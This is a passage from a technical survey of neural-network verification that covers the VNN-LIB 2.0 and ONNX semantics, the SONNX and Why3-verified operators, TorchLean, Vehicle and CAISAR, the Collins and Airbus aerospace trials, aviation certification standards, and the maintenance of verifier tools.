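SMT-LIB, the language VNN-LIB imitates, had less of this difficulty because an SMT-LIB query contains the whole problem. A VNN-LIB query refers to a network in a separate file. Roy and colleagues defend this choice because it lets a verifier read the same file that the product runs. But the query's meaning then depends on the meaning of the ONNX file, which also lacks a formal definition.

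Cordeiro and colleagues give the Conv operator as an example. In September 2024, its documentation described it only as computing an output from an input tensor and a filter. With the input [1, 2, 3] and the filter [1, 0, −1], a machine-learning framework multiplies matching entries and adds the products to get −2. In signal processing, convolution reverses the filter first, which gives 2. The description fits both calculations, and developers choose the right one because they already know how PyTorch behaves. The descriptions of some other operators refer developers to PyTorch, TensorFlow or the numerical library NumPy for details.

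ONNX's developers have acknowledged the problem. *03 Operators*, a set of their slides on operator definitions, lists a "clear and unambiguous specification" and a smaller set of core operators as goals, and proposes functions as a means to both. A function defines one operator as a small graph of others. Layer normalisation, for example, can become a sequence of means, differences, a square root and a division. This removes ambiguity from the composite operator, but the core operators still need their own definitions.

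ONNX also warns in its security documentation that a model can pass the ONNX checker and still contain nodes that break the specification. Loading a model does not run the checker, so a verifier has to call it explicitly.

### An interface between the query and the model

In July 2025, Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia asked *vnn-list*, a mailing list for the field, for comments on version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard. Daggitt (2025) announced its release that December in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. Roy and colleagues explained the theory behind it in a May 2026 paper.

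ONNX had no formal definition yet, and a definition tied to one ONNX release would soon have been out of date. VNN-LIB therefore uses an interface called a network theory, which lists all the information VNN-LIB requires about a model format. Each version of the format supplies the details.

| What a network theory supplies | In the case of ONNX |
|---|---|
| Number types and the values each contains | float32, int32 and others |
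| Formats for tensors and models | The structures stored in an ONNX file |
| References to intermediate values | The names of node outputs |
| Rules for the types of constants, tensors and models | For example, 1.1 is a float64 but not an int32 |
| Arithmetic and comparisons | Separate operations for each number type |
| The function that a model computes | No formal definition yet |

Each ONNX opset has its own theory, so if a later release adds a number type, only the theory changes, not VNN-LIB itself. The interface would also work for other formats, such as PyTorch's model files.

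The last row is the weak point, because VNN-LIB 2.0 gives each query an exact meaning relative to a definition of ONNX that nobody has completed. The standard is still an advance, because users can now tell whether a dispute about a result concerns the meaning of the query, which the standard defines, or what an operator such as Conv computes, which it does not define.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a programming language and proof assistant that rejects definitions whose parts do not fit together. The archived version, *VNNLIB 2.0* (April 2026), can serve as a basis for proofs about verifiers and other tools. Tool developers have good reason to follow the Agda version rather than the rules printed in the paper, because the paper's typing rule for isomorphic networks ends with the keyword for identical ones, apparently by mistake.

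### Property 2 in the new language

A VNN-LIB 2.0 query starts with a version number, declares the networks and then lists the assertions. Suppose that an ACAS Xu file has an input and an output of shape 1 × 5. After the version line, property 2 becomes:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X float32 [1,5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,5]))

(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.6)  (<= X[0,0] 0.6798577687)))
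(assert (and (>= X[0,1] -0.5) (<= X[0,1] 0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,2] -0.5) (<= X[0,2] 0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,3] 0.45) (<= X[0,3] 0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,4] -0.5) (<= X[0,4] -0.45)))

(assert (and (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,2])
             (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,3]) (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,4])))
```

The assertions still describe a violation, so users still have to negate their requirements by hand. The semantics now makes this explicit by defining a query as the question of whether some input makes all the assertions true. The user links the name "acas" to a model file when starting the verifier, not in the query itself, so the same query works for every ACAS Xu network with these shapes and for a new export whose internal names have changed.

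The type checker rejects indices outside the declared shape, such as Y[0,5], and comparisons between values of different number types. When the user supplies the model, its shapes and number types must match the declaration. But the checker cannot detect limits written in feet for a network that expects scaled values, because both are valid 32-bit numbers.

Declaring float32 also requires the network theory to specify whether a query may contain a decimal such as 0.6 and, if so, which number it denotes. This question did not arise in version 1.0. It arises with float32 because 0.6 has no exact 32-bit representation, and the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.600000024.

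Most verifiers reason about real numbers, so a strict reading of float32 would exclude them. The standard therefore includes a special type, real. An author who declares real instead of float32 lets the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers, and accepts that the result may not hold for the deployed program. A proof of the real version of property 2 has only theoretical soundness. Readers can see this from the type declared in the query, but a type checker cannot tell whether a verifier that accepts a float32 query actually models 32-bit arithmetic.

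### Several networks and hidden values

Some properties compare two runs of the same network. A network is monotonic, for instance, if a larger input never gives a smaller output. Instead of merging two copies into one file, users of version 2.0 can declare a copy:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1,1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [1,1])
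  (declare-output V float32 [1,1]))

(assert (< X[0,0] U[0,0]))
(assert (> Y[0,0] V[0,0]))
```

For the absolute-value network, X = −1 and U = 0 give outputs of 1 and 0, which satisfy both assertions, so the network is not monotonic. The "equal-to" line requires both declarations to use the same model file, so a verifier can reuse bounds from one copy for the other. If the two copies were merged into one file, the verifier would have to detect the repetition itself.

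A similar keyword, "isomorphic-to", declares two networks with the same graph but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues also mention quantisation, and the two networks may have different number types. However, the standard does not convert between types, so an assertion cannot directly compare a 32-bit floating-point output with an 8-bit integer one. An engineer would need a quantised model that converts its output back to floating point, or a query over real numbers.

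Queries can also refer to hidden layers by declaring a variable and giving the name of the corresponding value in the ONNX file. Exporters choose these names and may change them, so such a query is tied to one export.

The standard identifies inputs and outputs by order instead of name. This avoids most problems with renaming but introduces a small risk. If a new export swaps two inputs of the same shape and type, the query still passes the type checker, but every limit applies to the wrong input.

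Queries can still be long because the language has no loops or quantifiers and each reference must name a single element. Stating that two copies of a network receive the same 784-pixel image, for example, takes 784 equations.

### When the models use different opsets

A VNN-LIB query does not contain an opset number, so the verifier reads the number from the model file and uses the matching network theory. If a query involves several files with different opsets, the verifier should stop with an error.

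This rule prevents a Softmax node from being interpreted under the wrong definition, but it also rejects harmless combinations. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that SlimONNX's rewrite of an opset 17 model stays close to the original. SlimONNX writes opset 20, so the verifier should refuse the pair even if both files contain only operators whose definitions have not changed. The engineer has to convert the original to opset 20 first, which could introduce an error. Roy and colleagues mention discussions about relaxing the rule for compatible opsets.

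### Adoption by late 2026

The new standard came with parsers for C++, Python and Julia. Daggitt reports that they ran 2 to 1,000 times faster than the parsers in some existing verifiers. He also planned to have students help developers upgrade their tools. The Python package, *VNN-LIB Python*, can convert a query from the new format to the one used in earlier competitions, so the developer of an older verifier can support simple queries without changing the verifier's core.

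A verifier does not have to support every feature. The standard defines subsets of the language and a command that makes a verifier report what it supports, which may be only single networks. *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports for each registered release. Users can search it for tools that support both polynomial arithmetic and the Conv operator, for example. The database addresses a problem in the competition, where it was often unclear whether a missing result came from an unsupported operator. But the reports come from the tools themselves, and the database does not test whether a tool that lists Conv handles every variant of it.

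The competition introduced the new language gradually. In January 2026, the programme on VNN-COMP's website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, covered both versions. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set less than eight weeks between the deadlines for new benchmarks and final tool scripts. According to Ladner and colleagues' report, five of the 13 tools declared all four benchmarks that used only version 2.0. That is quick uptake for a standard released seven months earlier, although a declaration does not show that a tool solved anything.

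Commercial software has also adopted VNN-LIB. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* describes an interface, new in MATLAB R2026a, for checking VNN-LIB properties of ONNX networks. Its example uses the ACAS Xu benchmark, whose properties are older than VNN-LIB 2.0.

### A safety profile for ONNX

In 2024, members of the ONNX community formed a working group to create a safety-related profile, now known as SONNX (Safe ONNX). A profile is a version of a standard with additional restrictions for a particular use. Cordeiro and colleagues called the effort "still embryonic" in their 2025 paper. *Dependable AI*, an announcement by the Portuguese software company Critical Software, lists among the group's members the aerospace companies Airbus and Thales, the research organisations ONERA, CEA and IRT, and the University of Minho.

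The group focuses on the step after training, when engineers turn a model file into an executable program. In the 2026 conference talk *SONNX*, Jenn argues that this step has to preserve the model's meaning, which requires the format to have one precise meaning. The group wants to meet industrial safety requirements without diverging from ONNX. If it succeeds, existing software will be able to run models that follow the profile, and the profile's rules will exclude the unclear cases.

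For each operator, the group's method starts with a document that describes the calculation in words, mathematical notation and examples. The document also lists the restrictions on inputs and settings, and separates those of ONNX from those that SONNX adds. Engineers can read and criticise it without knowing formal logic.

The profile is not finished, and Roy and colleagues noted in 2026 that the group had not announced a release date. Critical Software has made the most public progress, with a set of formally verified operators that includes addition, matrix multiplication, convolution and the sigmoid. The accompanying repository, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describes them as a subset of the SONNX work, and ONNX itself has about 200 operators.

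### From a formula to verified C code

The verified operators use Why3, a program-verification platform that passes logical statements to automatic provers. Developers first translate the written description into an abstract specification. For the product of an m × p matrix A and a p × n matrix B, it would define each entry of the result as

Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ AᵢₖBₖⱼ.

At this level, a tensor is a function from positions to numbers. A computer stores it as one long array, and the second, concrete specification describes the loops that work on this array. If rows, columns and array positions are counted from zero, the entry in row i and column j of C is at position i·n + j, where n is the number of columns. If C has two rows and three columns, the entry in row 1 and column 2 is at position 1 · 3 + 2 = 5.

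The developers then prove that the concrete version refines the abstract one, so the loops produce exactly the result that the formula requires. The proof also has to show that no loop reads or writes outside its array. If the code wrongly calculates a position as i·m + j, tests on square matrices would not reveal the error, but the refinement proof would fail because it has to hold for matrices of all sizes.

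Why3 then generates C code from the concrete version. The repository also contains a specification of logistic regression, which multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies the sigmoid. Critical Software reports that it can prove properties such as robustness with the same approach.

A separate paper by the company covers the graph that connects the operators. The paper's abstract level allows any node to run once its inputs are available. For instance, the absolute-value network with a Neg node has three valid orders. The concrete level fixes one order, and the company proved that this order gives a correct result.

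These proofs do not establish that the abstract specification expresses the written description correctly, so someone still has to judge that. The user also has to trust Why3, its provers, the code generator and the C compiler. The build process compiles the generated files only to check their syntax. An auditor would need to know how the proofs treat rounding, especially in the sigmoid, which uses an exponential that C does not define to the last digit. Repeating the proofs requires particular versions of Why3 and the provers, and some proofs have steps that a user must reapply by hand.

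Few companies will run these C programs in place of their optimised libraries. Critical Software suggests using them as a reference for testing faster implementations. Such tests would have a firmer basis than comparing two unverified programs, but they would still cover only the inputs tested.

### One definition for running and proving

TorchLean avoids the export step by defining the network inside Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. A developer writes a model in a PyTorch-like style, and TorchLean turns it into a graph with a single definition for each operator. TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, train it and prove bounds.

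The definition does not fix the type of number. A linear layer is a sum of products plus a constant, which a user can interpret with real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals. Tensor shapes are part of the types, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible shapes. Broadcasting, in which a framework silently stretches a smaller tensor to match a larger one, must appear as an explicit step.

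TorchLean can also check the work of external verifiers. For the absolute-value network with x in [−1, 1], suppose a verifier provides a certificate with these ranges:

| Value | Claimed range |
|---|---|
| h₁ = relu(x) | [0, 1] |
| h₂ = relu(−x) | [0, 1] |
| y = h₁ + h₂ | [0, 2] |

The verifier finds the ranges, and Lean only has to check that each one follows from the earlier ones. An interval checker would reject a certificate that gave [0, 1] as the range for y without further justification, even though y does stay within that range. If the checker is correct, a bug in the verifier can therefore cause a rejected certificate, but not a false proof about the graph.

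*TorchLean* also reports a proof that its method for computing derivatives is correct for any well-typed graph whose operators have correct derivative rules. This matters for networks in physics, where a property may concern a rate of change. The paper specifies FlashAttention, a faster way to organise the attention calculation, and proves that it equals ordinary attention at the level of the mathematical definitions.

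The definition does not cover all the code that runs. On a graphics card, TorchLean calls external routines for operations such as matrix multiplication and convolution. The developers explicitly exclude these routines from the proofs, along with PyTorch and other external runtimes. A company that writes its model in TorchLean and deploys it with TensorRT would again have two implementations, and the proof would cover only one. If the company instead imports an existing ONNX model, the proof depends on the importer having interpreted the file correctly.

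### Vehicle and CAISAR

Vehicle and CAISAR leave the network in its usual format and improve how people write properties. Both provide a language in which an engineer can define a term such as "valid image" once and reuse it. The engineer can then state a requirement, for example that every valid image within a distance ε of a training image gets the same label. The tool reads the dataset, fills in the numbers and produces the low-level queries needed to check the requirement. Since VNN-LIB has no link to datasets, 500 images require at least 500 such queries.

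Vehicle is a functional programming language in which tensor sizes are part of the types, so its type checker can detect when a property gives a 28 by 28 image to a network that expects another size. Vehicle can also pass results to Agda, where engineers can combine them with a proof about a larger system. For example, they might prove that a car stays in its lane as long as the steering command remains within a limit, and use a verifier to show that the command stays within that limit. The overall proof then depends on the verifier's answer.

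CAISAR, from CEA, builds on WhyML, the language of Why3. It works with more verifiers than Vehicle does and lets several of them cooperate, but its type system is weaker and cannot express tensor sizes. *New release of CAISAR, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness* reports that editing two small files is enough for the developers to add another verifier that reads VNN-LIB. CAISAR can also translate the network itself into a logical formula for general-purpose solvers.

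*CAISAR release 2.0, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness* describes a different method for properties that involve several networks. In certain cases, CAISAR generates one ONNX file that contains all the networks and part of the property. The developers intend this file to preserve the networks' behaviour, but it is again a merged file that nobody deploys. VNN-LIB 2.0 could make this merging unnecessary for verifiers that support several networks.

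Users of Vehicle and CAISAR still have to choose a number type. In Cordeiro and colleagues' examples, Vehicle represents pixels as rational numbers and CAISAR uses 64-bit floating-point numbers, while many deployed networks use 32-bit numbers. Users also have to trust the translation into queries. A formal semantics for VNN-LIB makes it possible to prove such a translation correct, which was impossible for version 1.0.

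### The price of fixed definitions

A precise definition is most useful where the existing description is vague, as with Conv, or where someone wants a proof that a computer can check. It would not have prevented every error. For example, ONNX's documentation described both versions of Softmax, but TVM still applied the newer one to older files. A formal definition would have made that fault easier to demonstrate, but TVM's developers would still have had to implement both versions.

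A more obvious drawback of restricting the operators is that full coverage of a new type of network may take years, because every operator in SONNX needs a written description, two formal specifications and a proof. Functions could shorten this time by breaking a new operator down into existing ones. But this can make verification harder, because a verifier may compute much looser bounds for an operator such as layer normalisation when it analyses the steps separately.

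It is harder to decide how a definition should treat rounding. If it uses real numbers, no ordinary runtime follows it exactly, and proofs based on it don't guarantee the last digits of the output. Specifying every 32-bit result also requires fixing the order of addition, which excludes Winograd convolution and many parallel algorithms. A definition could instead allow a range of results for each input, but VNN-LIB 2.0 does not currently allow this because a network theory has to describe each output as a function, with a single result for each input.

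A runtime conforms to a definition only if its developers make it conform. A company can avoid part of this problem by deploying the verified C code itself, with compiler settings that preserve the order of operations. This is realistic for a small controller, but the code's plain loops would probably be too slow for a large image network.

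## Industrial trials, certification and the upkeep of tools, 2022–2026

Aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers have tried verifiers on their own networks, most of which are small. Verifiers gave definite answers within minutes for two of these designs. Approval for use in an aircraft requires more than such answers, and the industry's standard for machine learning was still in preparation in August 2025. Companies also depend on tools that small research teams maintain and that often include commercial software.

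### Collins Aerospace's bearing-life networks

Collins Aerospace, an American supplier of aircraft equipment, uses convolutional networks to estimate the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings from sensor readings over a period of time. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate. The company worked on the case with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and in April 2023 they published a joint report, ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance").

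Collins also gave three of the networks to the verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues describe them as having 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, 400 to 800 inputs, and only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs. Collins proposed three kinds of property:

- Robustness: the estimate must stay within limits when 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate must respond in a consistent direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%.
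- "If-then" properties: the estimate must lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

Each robustness or monotonicity query concerns the surroundings of one recorded input, but the engineers wanted the properties to hold everywhere. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced each global property with local ones at the points of the test dataset. Their method combines abstract interpretation, which computes sets that contain every possible output, with simulations that search for counterexamples. They left to future work the question of how closely the local properties approximate the global one.

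These networks are no longer difficult for verifiers. The competition allows six hours for all 62 queries, and six of the seven tools solved every one in 2025. Yet EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of the joint report, names scalability and applicability as the remaining challenges and calls for research on models with many more inputs. Only two tools had a result on the competition's other Collins benchmark, which is much larger.

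### Airbus's stress predictor

Airbus wants to plan maintenance for each aircraft according to the loads it has actually carried. Physical simulation of the resulting stress takes too long for routine use, so the company trains neural networks to imitate the simulation. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024), Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues tested research prototypes with 216 inputs, two hidden layers of 165 ReLUs and 81 outputs, one for each predicted stress.

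The property limits how far a prediction may move when every load changes by up to 5%. If x is the original input and x′ the changed one, each output fᵢ must satisfy

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1 if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10,

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05 · |fᵢ(x)| otherwise.

Airbus had previously checked this by sampling random inputs near each test point, which was slow and covered only part of the neighbourhood. The new procedure is to run an attack to look for counterexamples, use the incomplete method CROWN to try to prove the property for the remaining points, and then run a complete verifier on any points still unresolved. The researchers applied it to 1,000 test points on a computer with an Apple M2 Pro processor. The table compares two models trained for different numbers of epochs, or passes through the training data.

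| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Points where the attack found a counterexample | 442 | 448 |
| Points proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Points proved by the complete verifier | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three steps | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the complete verifier alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

Every point received a definite answer, and combining the methods saved a lot of time. The 23 hardest points of the second model took 307 of the 320 seconds.

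The many violations may be due as much to the property as to the networks. Suppose a stress is the difference between the contributions of two loads, 300 − 200 = 100. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress becomes 315 − 190 = 125. The property allows a change of only 5, so even a perfect model of this stress would fail. The limit also drops from 1 to about 0.5 just above a prediction of 10 and returns to 1 only at 20. Airbus's structural experts chose these values, but Ducoffe and colleagues now want to see whether looser limits are feasible.

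The proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of 1,000 points. A neighbourhood that spanned a tenth of the permitted range of each of the 216 loads would fill 10⁻²¹⁶ of the total volume. Real loads occupy only a small part of that volume because they depend on each other, but the researchers acknowledge that their method does not prove the property for the whole operating range.

Airbus's engineers took CROWN from the company's own library, decomon, and wrote the complete verifier themselves instead of using one of the competition's tools unchanged. The verifier uses Gurobi to solve the equations, so its proofs may share the weakness near the boundary that Jia and Rinard found in MIPVerify. Airbus has published its procedure as open-source software, so other companies can add their own verifiers.

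### A collision-avoidance network with a backup

A network that steers an aircraft is a more demanding case. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by a Collins researcher, describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. The analysis found that the network always turned away, as it should, when both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

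Collins and Boeing also demonstrated run-time assurance, an approach that does not rely on the network being correct. A conventional planner produces a second avoidance plan, a monitoring program predicts the aircraft's path under both plans, and a selector chooses between them. The scenarios included a deliberately defective network. This approach moves much of the safety argument to the monitor and the backup planner, which engineers can check with ordinary software methods. A company that can build a reliable backup therefore has less need for a proof about the network, but many perception tasks have no conventional program that could take over.

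### Requirements for a learned component

Aviation software normally has to meet DO-178C, a standard that assigns software a level according to the consequences of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to D (minor). For the more critical levels, developers trace the code back to requirements and measure how much of its structure their tests exercise. Cofer argues that neither practice works for a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement and full test coverage is too easy to reach.

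In the absolute-value network, for example, the tests x = −1 and x = 1 run every operation and put each ReLU in both of its states. Coverage is then complete, but the tests show nothing about the network's behavior on any other input.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write such standards, has been working since 2019 on a replacement for these practices. Cofer's talk outlines the draft as it stood in 2023.

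| Stage | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Learning | Define the operating conditions, collect complete and representative data, and train the model to its performance target |
| Verification of the trained model | Show that the model has no unintended behaviour |
| Implementation | Build and verify the software with traditional methods |
| Integration | Show that the implementation preserves the trained model's properties, and test it on the target hardware |

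Verifiers are most useful at the second stage, but the draft defines some familiar terms differently there. It uses "stability" for what most verification papers call robustness, meaning that small changes around a data point do not cause large changes in the output. In the draft, "robustness" concerns inputs near the edge of the operating conditions. A competition-style robustness proof therefore addresses what the draft calls stability.

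The last stage covers every step from the training framework to the hardware, so a proof about an exported file is not enough to complete it. The developer also has to check each translation or test the final program on the actual device.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers of the 2026 competition handled a small version of this problem by checking every counterexample in one fixed environment, ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU. A counterexample that missed the violation by at most 10⁻⁴ still earned points, but it could no longer be used to refute another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that results are reproducible in this fixed environment but still depend on the software. In certification, the reference environment would have to be the aircraft's own computer.

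### The status of the rules

The standard is now numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the American aviation authority, gives June 2026 as the committee's target for publication. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification* reports that a seventh draft had gone out for open consultation. Cofer's outline predates these stages, so the final requirements may differ in detail.

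The supporting material will take longer. EUROCAE lists June 2027 as the target date for a volume of supporting information and for a report on reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. Companies that adopt the standard early will have to interpret parts of it without this material.

EASA has published concept papers as guidance for machine learning and has since proposed formal rules. Its framework uses a W-shaped process, which adds a cycle of training and checking to the usual sequence of design and testing. Ducoffe and colleagues note that the guidance recommends formal methods for both the trained model and the version that will run. According to Cofer, ForMuLA led EASA to accept formal methods as an anticipated means of meeting several objectives.

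The framework does not prescribe a particular verifier, and ForMuLA deliberately recommends none. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a project launched in 2022 to recommend suitable methods and tools, states that several areas still need research before efficient means of compliance exist. A company can therefore propose a formal proof as evidence, but it must persuade the authority that both the proof and the tool are adequate.

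### When a proof replaces a test

An engineer may use any tool to look for faults. For certification, however, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody checks its output. The standard DO-330 describes qualification, and DO-178C sets the level, where 1 is the most demanding.

| Role of the tool | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
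| Its output becomes part of the airborne software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| It performs a check, and its result also justifies omitting other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| It only performs a check | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A program that compiles a network into machine code belongs in the first row because it could introduce an error. A verifier can only miss an error, so it belongs in the second or third row. For level A software, a verifier that only replaces a manual check would need level 5, and one whose proofs also let the company drop other tests would need level 4.

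At level 5, the user mainly has to specify what the tool must do in the project and show that the installed version does it. Level 4 also requires evidence from the tool's development, such as the tool's own requirements. A research group that changes its verifier before every competition is unlikely to have kept such records, but a company could freeze one version and produce the missing evidence.

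Qualifying the verifier matters less for counterexamples, because an engineer can check them by running the network. A company could also check proofs independently if the verifier supplied certificates like those TorchLean accepts. The company could then focus on qualifying a small checker rather than a large verifier that uses graphics cards and commercial solvers.

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, requires that the notation have a precise mathematical meaning, that the method never report a property as true when it may be false, and that the developer justify every assumption. Tests on the target computer remain necessary even when a proof replaces other tests.

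Most neural network verifiers would have difficulty meeting these conditions because ONNX still lacks a formal definition, which SONNX is meant to supply in part. The verifiers' proofs also assume real-number arithmetic. For a fully connected network, a developer could justify that assumption with a proven limit on rounding error, such as Murray's.

### Verifiers at their default settings

Competition results show what developers can achieve with their own tools. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) examined what a user might achieve. They ran eight complete verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers, 41 trained on MNIST and 38 on CIFAR-10. The experiments took about 16 years of processor time and one year of graphics-card time.

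For each network, they checked robustness on 100 images. The main analysis allows every pixel to change by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three of the 255 brightness steps. König's doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025), contains the same study and gives the number of queries that at least one tool answered. Five of the tools run on ordinary processors (CPUs) and three on graphics cards (GPUs).

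| Networks | Queries | Answered by a CPU tool | Answered by a GPU tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 2,500 | 1,913 | 2,308 |
| MNIST, ReLU and max-pooling | 400 | 5 | 128 |
| MNIST, tanh | 600 | 556 | 319 |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 600 | 581 | 307 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 2,500 | 972 | 2,364 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU and max-pooling | 100 | 0 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10, tanh | 600 | 0 | 497 |
| CIFAR-10, sigmoid | 600 | 0 | 547 |

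The GPU tools did better than the CPU tools in most categories, but not on MNIST networks with smooth activation functions. VeriNet, the only CPU tool that supports tanh, solved 556 of the 600 queries on these networks, while the GPU tools together solved 319. VeriNet was not useful on the CIFAR-10 networks with tanh.

Even tools that support the same networks often answer different queries. Between them, the three GPU tools answered 2,308 queries on the MNIST networks with ReLUs, but only 948 of those were answered by all three. An engineer who uses only one verifier may therefore get no answer to a query that another would have answered. König and colleagues suggest running several verifiers in parallel and stopping at the first answer, or training a program to choose a suitable one for each query. Both approaches require an engineer to install and maintain several verifiers.

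Operator support also varied. All eight tools handle ReLU, but only four handle sigmoid and three handle tanh. The researchers ran each tool only on networks it could process, so the table does not count unsupported operators as failures.

Competition teams see the benchmarks in advance and can adjust their tools to them. NNV's developers, for instance, choose different strategies for different benchmarks. Most verifiers have dozens of settings, and a user may lack the expertise to tune them. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning.

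The study's results still favor the tools because its networks came from the verification literature and had already been made suitable for verifiers. The researchers also counted a problem as solved whenever a tool gave a definite answer, although some tools did not return counterexamples that could be checked. Several tools have improved since the 2022 competition that guided their selection, so the exact numbers are out of date.

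SuperSimple, the minimal verifier in the 2026 competition, was written partly to estimate what non-experts can prove without specialised configuration or large computers. It finished ahead of several more complicated tools.

### Licences and changing teams

Many of the best verifiers depend on software that is not free. In 2025, α,β-CROWN needed a Gurobi licence for certain benchmarks, and NeuralSAT needed one generally. CORA and NNV required MATLAB. PyRAT is closed-source, but CEA offers free licences for academic research.

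The pattern continued in 2026. If the teams' own descriptions are right, each of the top seven tools was closed-source or needed Gurobi or MATLAB for at least some tasks, though the competition's summary table omits the Gurobi requirement for Vibecheck and Bright. The highest-ranked fully open-source tool that needed neither program was n2v, in eighth place. Its team created it by rewriting NNV in Python with direct support for PyTorch, expressly to make adoption easier.

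Licence fees probably do not deter a large manufacturer. Airbus already used Gurobi for its verifier, and engineers commonly work with MATLAB. The fees could matter more to a small medical-device company, or the licences to an auditor who wants to repeat a proof years later. Closed source code also makes it harder for outsiders to examine the bounding rules.

The competition version of a tool can also differ from the maintained one. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition entry in a separate repository, with a note that it is only for reproducing the results. A competition score therefore does not automatically apply to the version an engineer downloads. For NeuralSAT, the 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of the code, so either the tool did not change or someone copied the old entry.

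Students do much of the work on these tools. A student and a professor jointly lead the α,β-CROWN team. Of the six other members in 2025, one remained in 2026, and the team thanked four more for development work outside the benchmarks. On the nnenum team, only the supervisor appears in both years, and the code for the two entries is in different members' personal accounts.

Some teams change more slowly. All three of PyRAT's 2025 developers were still on the team in 2026, as were both of NeuralSAT's and all three of CORA's. SobolBox has a single developer. Even a stable university team offers limited assurance of continued support to a company that needs the same tool for the decades an aircraft stays in service.

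### Credit for engineering work

Researchers build careers on publications, and adding a missing operator or keeping up with a new opset seldom produces one. VNN-COMP has tried to improve the incentive. In 2025, its partner conference began to publish papers about competition entries, and four of the tools had one. The organisers cited SV-COMP, the software verification competition, as the model for these papers, and had also planned a publication track for benchmarks.

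These measures suggest that the organisers thought such work received too little credit. The claim that academic incentives cause the gaps in file support is an inference, because no experiment compares tools whose developers receive credit for maintenance with tools whose developers do not. The new papers also reward taking part in the competition, which may improve support for its benchmarks but leave an engineer's unusual model unsupported.

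Running the competition also costs money, since a tool that enters all 30 benchmarks of 2026 can use up to 147.5 hours of rented computer time. The organisers have now released their evaluation platform, so teams can test installation and execution on their own servers first. An engineer could also use it to check whether a verifier still installs.

### Competing explanations for slow adoption

Poor tooling is a plausible reason for slow adoption. DNNV's translations more than doubled the number of verifier and benchmark pairs that worked, without any new proof method. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the field prioritized algorithms and treated programming language support as secondary or unimportant. Ducoffe and colleagues, writing from industry, say that the lack of agreement on verification tools "dramatically limits" the use of networks like theirs.

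The Collins and Airbus trials weaken this explanation for small networks. Both companies used plain ReLU networks with conventional layers, which many verifiers can read, and neither trial shows that file support was the main obstacle. But engineers naturally choose such networks for a trial. The trials also provide little evidence about companies that gave up when their model did not load, since those companies had no results to publish.

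EASA names limited scale more directly than any other obstacle. Cofer expects complex vision networks to remain a problem at the highest levels of assurance because they are large and their requirements are hard to state. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls formal verification intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons and proposes statistical certification instead.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 competition instances on a network with 138 million parameters and millions of ReLUs, so that limit does not hold in general. Some of those instances let only one pixel vary, though, and the number of inputs that may vary often affects difficulty more than the number of neurons. Even for the small Airbus network, where proofs around 1,000 points took minutes, a proof for the full range of 216 loads remained out of reach, and better file formats would not change this.

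*Bounding the Black Box* also points out that such methods require access to the network's structure and weights. A company that buys a network from a supplier may not have them, however small the network is.

A verification project can stall because there is no useful property to prove, even before the network's size becomes a problem. Nobody can write down a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian", so researchers usually prove robustness instead. König and colleagues note that their study leaves out changes in contrast, brightness and rotation, which are closer to what happens in real camera images. A robustness proof also cannot show that the original label was right.

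Physical systems provide a better basis for writing properties, as Collins's if-then properties and the rules for avoiding another aircraft show. Yet Airbus's experts chose a stability requirement that may be too strict, and nearly half of the test points failed it. Writing a good property requires knowledge of both the equipment and the network, which improving a verifier cannot provide.

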